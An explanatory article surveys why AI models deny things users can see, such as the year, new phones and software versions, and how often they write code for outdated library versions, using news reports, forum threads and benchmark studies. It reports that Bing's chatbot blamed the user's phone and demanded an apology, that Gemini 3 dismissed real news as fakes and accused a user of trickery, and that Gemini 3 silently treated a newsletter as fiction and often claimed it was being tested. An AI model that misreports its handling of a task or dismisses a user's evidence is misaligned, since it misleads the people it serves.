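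A user who keeps following a model's wrong suggestions wastes time if they only lead to the wrong menu, but can do damage if they involve changing settings or deleting files. In *LLMs are not software support*, a thread on the forum for the writing program Scrivener, an experienced user describes helping someone who had spent a long time on ChatGPT's irrelevant fixes. The helper solved the problem in about five minutes by asking two questions. Another member replied that the last person they had helped after a session with an AI had permanently lost data.

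## Why do models deny things the user can see?

Besides inventing menus, a model can tell users that something in front of them doesn't exist. This is usually something newer than most of its training data, such as a phone, a software version or the current year. Correcting the model doesn't always help. If it sticks to its denial, it has to explain what the user is looking at, and it tends to blame the user, the device or the evidence.

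### Arguments about the year

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built with OpenAI's technology, to its search engine Bing. Within a week a user had asked it when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. Pringle (2023) reports in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* that the chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet. It gave the release date as 16 December 2022 and the current date as 12 February 2023, and said the February date came first.

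The chatbot then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. The user checked their phone's calendar and reported that it was 2023. The chatbot suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or that the user had changed its date by accident, and later demanded an apology. This account comes from screenshots that users posted. When Pringle showed such replies to Microsoft, a spokesperson said the system might make mistakes during its preview.

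The chatbot had just stated the date, so a missing date can't explain its error. It also gave the correct date when asked directly, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*. It may have relied on articles that predated the film's release and described December 2022 as the future. Once it had written that the film was not yet out, the rest of its argument depended on the year being 2022.

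Two years later, a user of Google's Gemini 2.5 could read the reasoning behind a similar denial. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, the user told the model that it was 3 April 2025. The model compared this with what it called its internal clock, which put the date in April 2024. It had no such clock, as another member of the forum pointed out. It then listed four possible reasons for the user's message:

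- a typo, which it considered the most likely
- a sincere mistake about the year
- a test of the model
- a wrong clock on the user's computer.

The list leaves out the correct explanation, which is that the model's own information was out of date.

Such a mistake can waste a user's time even when the conversation isn't about the date. Another forum member described asking for help with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network. The model kept attributing the problem to a wrong date on the user's machines. This was plausible because wrong clocks can stop people logging in to such a network, so users may look for a clock fault before they realise that the model has the date wrong.

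Gemini 3 had the same trouble in November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried the model the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, it would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of "trying to trick it". When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, the model called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. He eventually realized he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he did, the model confirmed the headlines he had given it and told him that he had been right about everything and its "internal clock was wrong".

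The headlines were the same as before, but now the model had found them itself. It makes some sense to trust a search more than a user's upload, because users can fake pictures or pass on fakes without knowing it, as Brice's customer did with the screenshot of Easy Data Transform. But forgery is a far-fetched explanation for a large, consistent set of news stories when the alternative is that time has passed since training, which is true of every model in use. Karpathy suspected he had been given an early version with outdated standing instructions, so his experience may not be typical of the released model.

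Even so, users of the released model found similar doubts in its written reasoning. One asked it to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The standing instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, which the model took to be in the future, so it decided to treat the newsletter as fiction and returned ordinary edits without mentioning this. In February 2026 another user asked who led the US Department of War and got the right answer, although in its reasoning the model had described the search results as looking like satire or an alternate reality. Search therefore doesn't always remove the doubt. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model has accepted the evidence or is just answering as if it were true.

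### Denied products and versions

For technical help, denials of products and software versions matter more than disputes about the year. In T3's *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists* (2025), editor-in-chief Mat Gallagher describes asking ChatGPT about phones in June 2025. It told him that the iPhone 16 was "expected in Fall 2024". Gallagher had reviewed the iPhone 16 Pro, which had been on sale for almost nine months. He pointed ChatGPT to his review, but it replied that he seemed confused and that the phone had not come out.

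ChatGPT then answered a differently worded question with information about the iPhone 16, including pictures. It evidently had access to the facts it had denied, though perhaps only the second question led it to search the web. *How can I know what model I'm actually using?* describes a similar case involving a model labelled Claude in Antigravity, Google's program for writing code. The model said that it didn't know the result of the 2024 US election because the election came after its cutoff, but gave the exact electoral vote count in the same response. So a model may be wrong even when it says that it has no record of something.

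Models can wrongly reject a new version number when it breaks a pattern. MacRumors' *macOS Tahoe* explains that in 2025 Apple gave all its operating systems the number 26, so macOS 26 followed macOS 15. In *Cursor Bugbot doesn't know iOS / Xcode 26 exists*, a developer complains that Bugbot, Cursor's automated code reviewer, reported that iOS 26 "doesn't exist" whenever the developer's code checked for it. Bugbot also rejected version 26.0.1 of Xcode, Apple's program for building apps, on the grounds that current versions were typically 15 or 16. A model trained only on the old numbering would predict Xcode 17 next and could easily treat 26 as a mistake.

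In another case, three automated reviewers accepted a false claim that a version of checkout didn't exist. Checkout is a component on the code-sharing site GitHub that copies a project's code onto the machine that will test it. On 15 March 2026, justin808 (2026), in *Fix claude-code-review checkout action version*, proposed replacing version 6 with version 4 because "v6 does not exist". Greptile described version 4 as the latest and gave the change five out of five for confidence. Claude called it a correct fix and repeated that version 6 did not exist. Bugbot's summary made the same claim, and justin808 adopted the change the next day.

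Version 6 did exist. *update readme/changelog for v6* (sciple, 2025) had added version 6.0.0 to the component's list of changes on 20 November 2025, almost four months earlier. By July 2026 the developers were preparing version 7.0.1, according to the file history in GitHub's *Action for checking out a repo*.

The three reviewers' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because all three could see the proposal and may have copied its claim. Their training data may also have had the same gap. The only test justin808 listed was a check of the file's formatting. If version 6 had been missing, GitHub would have stopped with an error at the checkout step, but the proposal quotes no such error. The change probably did little harm, since the project's other uses of checkout were already on version 4. But it shows how a false denial can get into a project when nobody checks the list of releases.

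Coding assistants also replace the names of new AI models with older ones. In *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant*, Luiz_Gabriel_dos_San reports that Google's coding assistant kept replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite with a preview version from April 2025. The user had written a project file explaining that the April version was older, but the assistant rewrote the file and removed the explanation. The user blames the assistant's built-in guidelines, which apparently recommended the April version, so this may not have been a denial.

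*Best Practice for Gemini AI Studio to use Gemini & Google Cloud* describes a clearer case, in which the user could not get Gemini to recognise the 2.5 Pro model for longer than one reply, even after giving it links to the documentation. Links don't help if the model can't open them or doesn't try.

A model's own name is one of the facts least likely to appear in its training data, because developers usually announce the name after collecting most of the data. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, a Cursor user found that a model labelled Sonnet 4.5 didn't know that the newer Claude models existed, and suspected that Cursor was supplying an older model. A forum reply said that models identify themselves unreliably even when people use them directly through Anthropic. The user was right that the model lacked this knowledge, but Cursor may well have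 been supplying Sonnet 4.5 as labelled.

### Where the denials might come from

The best-supported explanation is that models treat a gap in their training data as evidence about the world. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes this in tests of coding agents. The team behind the SharePoint Framework, a kit for extending Microsoft's SharePoint websites, was preparing a new command-line tool for starting projects and wanted to know, before releasing it widely, whether agents would use it.

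The agent used the old tool, and when the testers explicitly told it to use the new one, it treated their wording as imprecise. In another Microsoft evaluation, a model's reasoning included the possibility that a new tool might have come out, but the model chose the established one as the standard approach. Microsoft says the model had found too little evidence of the new tool.

Microsoft doesn't say which models it tested or how often this happened. It also gives a second reason for the failures. A name such as "the SharePoint Framework CLI" sounds like a description of any command-line tool for the framework, so the agent may have thought the testers meant the old one. In that case, it misunderstood the request rather than denying that the new tool existed. Gemini 2.5's reasoning is less ambiguous, because the model stated both dates and chose its own. A model's written reasoning may leave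 out some of what produced its answer, but here it matches what the model told the user.

Models may also deny real things because they were trained to reject false premises. Developers want a model to object when someone asks about a product that doesn't exist, rather than invent an answer. But a model with old data can mistake a new product for an invented one, so this training could make it deny real features more often. For example, a model that denied every feature it had no record of would have been right about Soundslice's support for tablature until the company built it, and wrong afterwards. This explanation is conjecture, since none of these cases shows how the model was trained. A developer could test it by asking the same questions about new and invented products before and after such training.

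Wariness of manipulation may also play a part, since Gemini 3 wrote that Karpathy was trying to trick it. Some people have guessed that this wariness is a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of a model. But Gemini's suspicion may have resulted from the denial rather than caused it. If the model already treated 2024 as the current year, forgery was an obvious way to explain articles dated 2025. Bing's chatbot similarly blamed the user's phone.

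Gemini 3's output also often raised the possibility that it was being tested. The newsletter writer reported that it frequently gave a probability of over 99% that it was in a simulated environment. During an ordinary coding task, its estimates that it was being evaluated ranged from 10% to 65%. The writer speculated that Google had trained the model on so many tests that it came to expect them everywhere. But a model that suspects a test doesn't have to deny the date it is given, because a tester can give the correct one.

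Several of these explanations may apply to the same reply. There is little evidence about how often current models deny real things, because nearly all the cases are anecdotes from individual users.

### When no record means no such thing

It is sometimes right to conclude that something doesn't exist because the model has no record of it. The conclusion depends on how likely the model would be to have a record if the thing did exist. Let p be the chance that the thing exists before the model takes the missing record into account, and m the chance that the model would have no record of it even if it existed. Assuming that a model never has a record of something that doesn't exist, the chance that the thing exists, given no record, is

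p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose one user mentions an iPhone 9 and another mentions a software version that would have come out around the model's cutoff. Apple went from the iPhone 8 to the iPhone X and never sold an iPhone 9. If it had, a current model would almost certainly have learned of it from years of reviews, repair guides and advertisements. The model could easily have missed the software version. The table starts by giving each a 50% chance of existing. Its last column assumes that a user is 20 times as likely to report seeing the thing if it exists as if it doesn't.

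| Claim | Chance of no record if it exists | Chance it exists, given no record | Chance after the user reports seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An iPhone 9 | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| A recent software version | 90% | 47% | 95% |

The figures are invented, but they show why the same reply can be sensible in one case and unreasonable in the other. The missing record almost rules out the iPhone 9, and a model should still doubt it after the user's report, because the phone may be counterfeit or the user may have misread the name. The missing record hardly changes the odds that the software version exists, so the model should accept the user's report unless it has another reason for doubt.

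Microsoft calls an agent's preference for the old tool rational given its training data. That is fair when a developer asks for a new project without naming a tool, but much less convincing when the developer names the new tool, because people seldom ask for tools that don't exist, and a model's training data can be expected to lack recent ones.

A claim that something is the latest version is especially likely to expire. "Version 4 of checkout exists" will stay true, but "version 4 is the latest" becomes false as soon as version 5 comes out. If new versions arrive at random, once every T months on average, the chance that at least one has appeared in the t months since the model's effective cutoff is

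1 − e^(−t/T)

About eight months passed between version 6.0.0 of checkout and preparations for version 7.0.1. If major versions come eight months apart on average, a model whose knowledge of checkout is eight months old has a 63% chance of being wrong about the latest one. After 16 months, the chance is 86%.

A model can be certain that time has passed since its training data ended, so it should expect the current date to be later than its data, even without a record of anything new. The reviewers of the checkout change could likewise have expected newer versions than they knew about. They could truthfully have said that they knew of no version 6 and that somebody should check the list of releases before going back to version 4.

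## How often do models write code for the wrong version?

It is hard to measure how often models get menus or product versions wrong, but code allows better measurements. A researcher can install a specific version of a library (a collection of ready-made functions) and run the model's program with it. If the program calls a function that this version lacks, it stops with an error, so nobody has to judge whether the answer looks right.

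*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the right answer depends on the version. The task is to calculate a Bessel function, a standard function in physics and engineering, using PyTorch's own functions if possible. PyTorch 1.10 has a function for this, torch.special.i0. According to the paper, earlier versions don't have the torch.special group of functions, so the program has to use another library, for example by calling scipy.special.i0. If a model writes torch.special.i0 for a user with one of those earlier versions, the code will fail.

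### When the model is told the version

GitChameleon 2.0 contains 328 code-completion problems based on 26 Python libraries. Each problem gives the model a library version and the start of a program to complete. Misra and colleagues spent about 350 hours finding library changes that break existing programs and writing problems about them. They chose versions released between 2014 and 2023, which most of the models had probably seen in training. The difficulty is therefore to choose the right version's functions from the several versions the model has learned.

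A solution counts as correct only if it passes tests the model doesn't see. The best models got about half the problems right on one attempt. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 51.2%, but its lead over the next few models is within the margin of error. The table shows how much two kinds of help raised the scores of five other models.

| Model | One attempt | After seeing an error message | With documentation |
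|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 67.1% | 54.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 61.3% | 52.4% |

To get the error messages, the researchers ran a failed program on one simple test and showed the model the result. In one case, GPT-4.5 had passed a batch of matrices to a SciPy function that accepts only one at a time in version 1.8.1. After seeing an error message that the function required a square matrix, the model wrote a second program that handled the matrices one by one. But every model improved more on the simple test than on the hidden ones, so some repairs fixed only the fault that the model had seen.

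The documentation results probably understate how much documentation can help. A search program chose three documents for each problem and found only about half of the relevant ones, so the results don't show how well a model does when given the right page.

Misra and colleagues also tested agents that could search the web, and found that running code generally helped them more than searching did. A GPT-4o agent that searched with DuckDuckGo solved 23.9% of the problems, compared with 49.1% for GPT-4o answering directly. With a different search tool, the GPT-4o agent went from 25.4% to 50.0% when it could also run its code. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained much less from running code, and did slightly worse with one of the search tools. One coding assistant got the Bessel problem wrong despite several web searches.

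The failure rate of about 50% is an upper limit on version errors, because programs can fail for other reasons. For example, two models failed a problem that required the logarithm of a probability in PyTorch 1.9, but neither program was simply out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a mathematical mistake, using a method that was inaccurate for large negative numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro called log_cdf on an object that has no such function, apparently confusing PyTorch with another library.

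The results for different kinds of change suggest that versions were a large part of the difficulty. Models did worst on problems about features that a library had added in a particular version, solving 25% to 50% of them on one attempt. They solved 55% to 65% of the problems in which an existing function had changed its behaviour. To solve the first kind, a model has to know when the feature was added, and much of the code it learned from probably doesn't include that information. Misra and colleagues did not test human programmers, so it is unclear how hard the problems are for people working from memory.

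### When nobody states a version

People often ask for code without saying which version they have. In these cases, researchers can count how often the model uses a deprecated API, a function that the library's makers are withdrawing. It may keep working for years, but code that calls it will fail once they remove it.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* that an earlier study, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, found 37.4% of GPT-3.5's calls to be deprecated. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the rate also depends on the code around the call.

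Liu and colleagues collected 65,596 functions in which a programmer had used an up-to-date call. They cut off each function just before that call and had three small models complete each one five times. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder used the deprecated call at least once for just over 6,000 of the functions, or 9%. The other two models did so for 6% and 8%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's. They count functions instead of calls, and many completions used neither the old call nor the new one. The code before the cut also came from programs that used the new call, which may have steered the models towards it. A user with an old program gives the model a hint towards the old call instead.

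### When the model chooses the version

A model may also have to specify which version of a library to install. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They asked for the versions either in comments beside the lines that load the libraries or in a separate requirements file, which lists what to install.

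How often a model named a library's version depended heavily on the format. GPT-5.4 named one for 95% of libraries in the comments but only 6% in the requirements file. Without a version number, Python's installer normally fetches the latest release that meets any other constraints, and the code may no longer work with that release.

The versions that models named in comments were usually old. The median version named by GPT-5.4 came out about 16 months before its knowledge cutoff. Across the ten models, the median ranged from 9 to 31 months. But the models at both ends of that range have no official cutoff, so Wang and colleagues asked the models for their cutoffs, which is unreliable.

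The models also tended to choose the same versions. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. Wang and colleagues think this is because older releases appear in far more of the training text. Nearly 3,000 of the version numbers matched no published release at all. For example, several models gave version 4.8.0 of the image library OpenCV, whose real version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74.

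Wang and colleagues checked whether each answer's libraries would install together and whether an automatic checker found errors in the code. Between 37% and 80% of the answers with versions in comments failed, depending on the model, most often because the libraries would not install.

To separate failures caused by bad versions from those caused by bad code, the researchers also used 724 tasks with ready-made tests. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from their counts of programs that passed, failed or stopped before any test could run. The last column shows the results when the researchers supplied suitable versions.

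| Model | Programs that reached the tests | Passed, of those that reached them | Passed when given versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 47% | 46% |

GPT-5.4 passed 49% of all the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7%. Most of the difference came from whether the versions they chose would install. The two models did about equally well on the programs that reached the tests, and again when they were given versions. The comparison is imperfect because the programs that reached the tests may have been easier, and Claude sometimes wrote invalid code when adding the comments.

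In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took answers whose libraries would not install, kept the code the same, and tried versions of those libraries up to three releases earlier or later. This solved the installation problem in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model.

Whether a library version works also depends on the user's computer. The main tests used Python 3.12, which no longer includes distutils, a component that many older libraries need during installation. DeepSeek-V3.2's answers passed the compatibility check on 34% of the tasks with Python 3.12, but on 91% with Python 3.10, so many of its choices would have suited someone with the older Python. The user can check which Python version they have, but the model doesn't have that information unless someone provides it.

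### Versions with known security flaws

An old library version can install without trouble and still be unsafe. When the models gave library versions in comments, 37% to 56% of the answers included at least one with a publicly listed security flaw. Most of these flaws were public before the model's cutoff.

These figures overstate the risk from the models' choices. Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and when a model named no version, they counted the latest release as of February 2026. The most common vulnerable version in their results is 6.0.1 of Django, a library for building websites, which appears 400 times across the ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after most of the models' cutoffs, so the models can have chosen that version in only a few of those 400 cases.

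The effect of a model's own version choices is clearer for GPT-5.4, which named nearly all its versions in the comments but left almost all of them to the latest release in the requirements file. Its answers included a vulnerable version 46% of the time with comments and 28% of the time with the requirements file. Its own choices may therefore have added about 18 percentage points, although the code was not identical in the two formats.

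Telling GPT-5.4 to avoid versions with known flaws reduced the figure only from 46% to 44%, and the same instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.6's result slightly worse. Giving GPT-5.4 a list of safer versions reduced its figure to 11%. The model evidently couldn't work out from memory which versions were safe, but it could use that information when given it.

### Results for the newest models

These measurements are dated. The models in the GitChameleon table came out in 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *LibEvoBench* (2026), published in June, tests knowledge of individual library releases in models up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It finds that performance falls for some releases, and that how close those releases are to the models' cutoffs does not explain the drop. Adding a description of the required function raised scores by 10 to 20 points. The tests allowed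 no step-by-step reasoning, so they may understate what these models can do in normal use.

Later publications don't fill the gap. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (September 2026) runs programs with old and new library versions, but it keeps only tasks on which GPT-5.4's code failed with at least one version, so its scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary work. The newest OpenAI model in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (October 2026) is GPT-5.

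There appear to be no published results of this kind for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models. They are much better programmers than the models in these studies and probably make fewer such errors, but they may still choose old versions. Qwen3.5 had the latest self-reported cutoff of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested, yet the median version it chose dated from June 2023.

### Changing what the model has learned

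Retraining a large model every time a library changes would be very expensive. Researchers have tried two cheaper ways of correcting outdated calls, both on small models.

Model editing makes a limited change to the weights so that the model writes the new call instead of the old one. Lin and colleagues tested ten methods on three models. The most effective, AdaLoRA, trains a small set of added weights and concentrates them where they matter most. Models edited this way wrote the new call in at least 98% of the cases used for editing, and in 58% to 74% of cases when different code needed the same call. But on unrelated code, they made the same call as before only about half the time.

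Lin and colleagues then restricted the changes to the layers that mattered most for the particular function. This version, AdaLoRA-L, left the call unchanged in 80% to 88% of the unrelated cases. But even when an edited model got the function's name right, the rest of the line could differ from the programmer's. When different code needed the same call, only 10% to 21% of the edited models' lines matched the programmer's exactly, though some of the others may also have worked.

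When Liu and colleagues tested AdaLoRA-L on a larger collection of cases, it severely damaged the models. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder's success rate fell from 57% to zero, Qwen2.5-Coder's from 52% to 4%, and StarCoder2's from 32% to 7%. They attribute the damage to the large number of edits. A method that can safely correct a few calls may therefore be unsuitable for keeping a model up to date with whole libraries.

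Their own study examined unlearning, which makes the deprecated call less likely without prescribing what the model should write instead. This suits code because there are often several good ways to complete a program. The best of the eight methods, gradient difference, trains the model away from completions that use the deprecated call and towards other completions it had already produced.

In cases chosen because Qwen2.5-Coder had used a deprecated call, gradient difference cut the share of completions with that call from 34% to 5%. The share with the recommended replacement rose from 20% to 35%, and the HumanEval score hardly changed. The side effects were larger for DeepSeek-Coder, which kept the same call in only 76% of unrelated completions. A cruder method, training on random answers, almost eliminated the old calls but reduced Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score to below 1%.

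Unlearning was also harder for functions that became deprecated after the model's cutoff, which a model is least likely to know about. Both approaches require access to the weights and a list of what has changed, so users of commercial chatbots can't apply them. It is unclear how well they would work on much larger models.

### When the old call is the right one

Models that never wrote deprecated calls would also cause problems, because many programs have to run on older systems. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (Mahmud, Che and Yang, 2026) examined 1,000 deprecated Android functions and other program elements, along with 4,336 examples of how developers had updated their code.

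For instance, Android replaced getCurrentHour, which reads the hour from an on-screen time picker, with getHour. Older versions of Android don't have getHour, so developers commonly make the app check the phone's version, then use getHour on newer phones and getCurrentHour on the rest. A model that had completely unlearned getCurrentHour couldn't write that app. For 14% of the 1,000 elements, Android recommends no replacement, so a developer may have to keep the old call or redesign part of the app.

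Models can handle many of these updates when they know what kind of change is involved. Mahmud and colleagues gave a language model 156 update tasks, and it got 139 right with the original instructions. It got 147 right when they added the type of change and the usual way to handle it, including any version check. Someone still has to decide which Android versions the app should support, and a model can't learn that from Android's documentation.

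## Do models use the evidence the user gives them?

A version number, error message or screenshot from the user may contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. In the standard test, they first ask a model a question to find out what it answers from memory. Then they put a statement that contradicts that answer into the context, ask again, and record whether the model follows the statement or keeps its original answer.

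The test shows which answer the model gives but not why. Suppose a user writes that their phone runs iOS 27 and that Settings has no Messages item. If the model repeats the old path, it may have missed the evidence or rejected it, as Gemini 3 rejected Karpathy's news articles. It may also accept the evidence but fail to apply it, for example by sending the user to the new Apps section and then giving the rest of the old path. Repeating the evidence might correct an oversight, but it probably won't help a model that can't work out the correct directions from it.

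### Early experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by changing a name. One question asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, and came with a passage about the declaration of war on Germany. The researchers replaced Germany with Taiwan and checked whether the model's answer changed too. They summarised the results as

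memorisation ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither.

Models went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on a general set of questions, and up to 75% of the time when trained on questions about news. Larger models had higher memorisation ratios, though all the models were small by today's standards. The models did worst on questions they had seen in training. Adding altered passages to the training data almost eliminated the problem.

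Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models ignored edited passages because the edits left the text incoherent. One edited passage called London the capital of the USA and said it had the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The researchers then had ChatGPT write whole passages that were false but coherent, and the models mostly followed them.

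GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 9% when it received two passages that both contradicted its memory. The ratio rose to 65% when one of the two supported its memory, and was 50% with three passages, one supporting its memory and two contradicting it. The order of the passages mattered little for GPT-4 but a lot for some other models. Google's PaLM 2 had a ratio of 39% when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came last.

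Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how a model's confidence in its own answer affects whether it follows a document that contradicts it. They gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, with documents in which they had changed the answer by varying amounts. For three of the models, they could also see the probability the model assigned to the answer it gave without the document. The higher that probability, the less often the model followed the document. In the steepest case, a 10-percentage-point rise in the probability went with a 4.5-point fall in how often the model followed the document.

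It also mattered how far the document's figure was from the model's own answer. GPT-4o gave 20 mg from memory as the maximum daily dose of one drug, but adopted the correct figure of 30 mg when the document had it. It also adopted 45 mg when the researchers changed the figure to that, but went back to 20 mg when they changed it to 300 mg.

These models accepted false evidence far more often than they rejected true evidence. When only the document was right, they kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Wu and colleagues then tried using the answer the model gave without the document whenever the model was relatively more confident in that answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but it wrongly kept its own answer about four times as often. A developer who makes a model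 more resistant to false evidence may therefore also make it harder to correct.

### When the model has already answered

In most of these experiments, the model receives the contradicting statement along with the question. In a help conversation, the model has usually answered before the user objects, and its answer is still in the context.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested both arrangements with 450 questions on facts such as who directed a film. In the first, a false statement came just before the question. In the second, the answer the model gave without seeing the false statement appeared as its previous reply, followed by a message that a new source disagreed, then the false statement, then the question again. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement. The last column covers only the one-third of questions with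 the best-known subjects.

| Model | Statement given with the question | Statement given after the model's answer | After the model's answer, best-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% |

All the statements were false, so a model was right to keep a correct answer. But a model might also reject a user's true correction, especially on a subject it saw often in training. The old path to the iPhone's Messages settings is probably one such subject, because many guides describe it.

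The model's resistance seems to depend on its earlier answer appearing as its own reply. When Jeripity Venkata instead told GPT-5.5 what it had answered in the same message as the false statement, the model followed the statement 98.2% of the time. If this carries over to technical help, a user who gives the software version in the first message may get better results than one who mentions it after a wrong answer.

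The experiment is a limited guide to help conversations. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory, so some may have had no firm answer to begin with. An unsourced claim about a film is also weaker evidence than a user's report of what their own phone shows, and a model may accept the report more readily.

Instructions had a larger effect than anything else Jeripity Venkata tried. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false statement almost every time when told to use only the document. Telling them to use their own knowledge reduced this to 6% for GPT-5.5, but only to 71% for DeepSeek V3.

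*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that telling a model to use only the supplied passage doesn't always work. The study gave models passages that contradicted their memory, some plausible and some absurd. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. Even when told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its memory.

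The contradictions made little difference when the models only had to copy out the relevant sentence, which suggests that they could find the evidence but went wrong when they had to answer from it. They also had trouble ignoring evidence. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89% with a supporting passage to 34% with a plausible contradiction.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may have had different results because their tests were different. Jeripity Venkata's statements usually replaced one believable name with another, whereas GPT-5.2 had to choose an absurd answer. A user's report can also look absurd to a model with old data, for example when macOS jumps from version 15 to version 26.

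For short, plausible statements, the problem seems to have shrunk. In 2023, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 9% of the time even when two passages contradicted it, while GPT-5.5 failed to follow a one-sentence statement less than 2% of the time. Both experiments used questions from PopQA, but the comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.5 because Xie and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's memory was firm. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still showed substantial resistance to evidence once they had answered. Neither Jeripity Venkata nor Sun and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or anything newer.

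### Accepting a change and using it correctly

A model that accepts a new film director only has to repeat the name, but one that accepts a change to a software library still has to write a program that uses the library correctly. That program may fail even though the model followed the evidence.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 real changes to eight Python libraries for data analysis and machine learning. The libraries' makers had deprecated or removed a function and recommended another in 45 cases, modified a function in 128, and added a new one in 97. The researchers described each change to 11 models and asked for a short program that used the updated function. For example, they told the models that SciPy had removed scipy.histogram and that programs should use numpy.histogram instead.

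GPT-5 mini judged whether each program tried at all to adopt the change, and the researchers then ran those that did, using the library version that introduced it. When the models received only the description, 74.64% of the programs adopted the change, and 42.55% of those ran successfully. When the models also received the function's full documentation, 92.87% adopted the change, and 66.36% of those ran successfully. Overall, about a third of all the programs adopted the change and ran successfully with the description alone, compared with about 60% with the documentation.

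The description alone often left out details, such as the names and order of a new function's parameters, so the model had to guess them. The resulting failures show a lack of evidence more than a failure to use it, so the results with documentation are a better test. The table gives averages across the 11 models, calculated from their individual results.

| Type of change | Adopted, with documentation | Ran, of those | Ran, with reasoning and self-checking |
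|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for a deprecated function | 95% | 77% | 79% |
| Modification of an existing function | 87% | 58% | 68% |
| New function | 97% | 64% | 75% |

Modifications were the hardest, even though they were often the smallest changes. The models probably already knew many of the recommended replacements. A modified function usually keeps its name, and perhaps only one parameter changes, so most of the code the model has learned is still correct. Ashik and colleagues think this similarity makes models return to the old usage. Menus may cause the same difficulty when a redesign changes only one step in a familiar path.

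For the last column of the table, the researchers asked the models to reason about the documentation before writing the program, then check the program against it and correct any errors. This raised the overall share of adopted programs that ran from 66.4% to 73.9%. The reasoning alone added less than two points, so most of the gain came from the check. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise some of its own errors when it compares the finished program with the documentation.

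Even with reasoning and self-checking, 195 programs did not adopt the change at all. In 42% of these, the model ignored the update. For example, when GPT-4o mini was asked to use NumPy's new unique_values function, it called the older unique function and stored the result in a variable named unique_values, a name it had evidently taken from the context. Another 16% of the programs used only the old function, and 12% mixed old and new. When the library had added a function, 63% of the failures to adopt it involved a function the model had made up.

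A further 781 programs adopted the change but did not run. In 27% of these the model used the wrong parameters, and in 16% it made a wrong assumption about how the function behaves. But 48% failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors, so the share of programs that ran understates how well the models used the documentation.

The automatic judge is another source of error. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as a grader, sometimes rejected answers that were faithful to the passage because they contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5 mini could similarly misjudge a program that uses a function it wasn't trained on. However, GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs, so such errors are unlikely to change the overall results.

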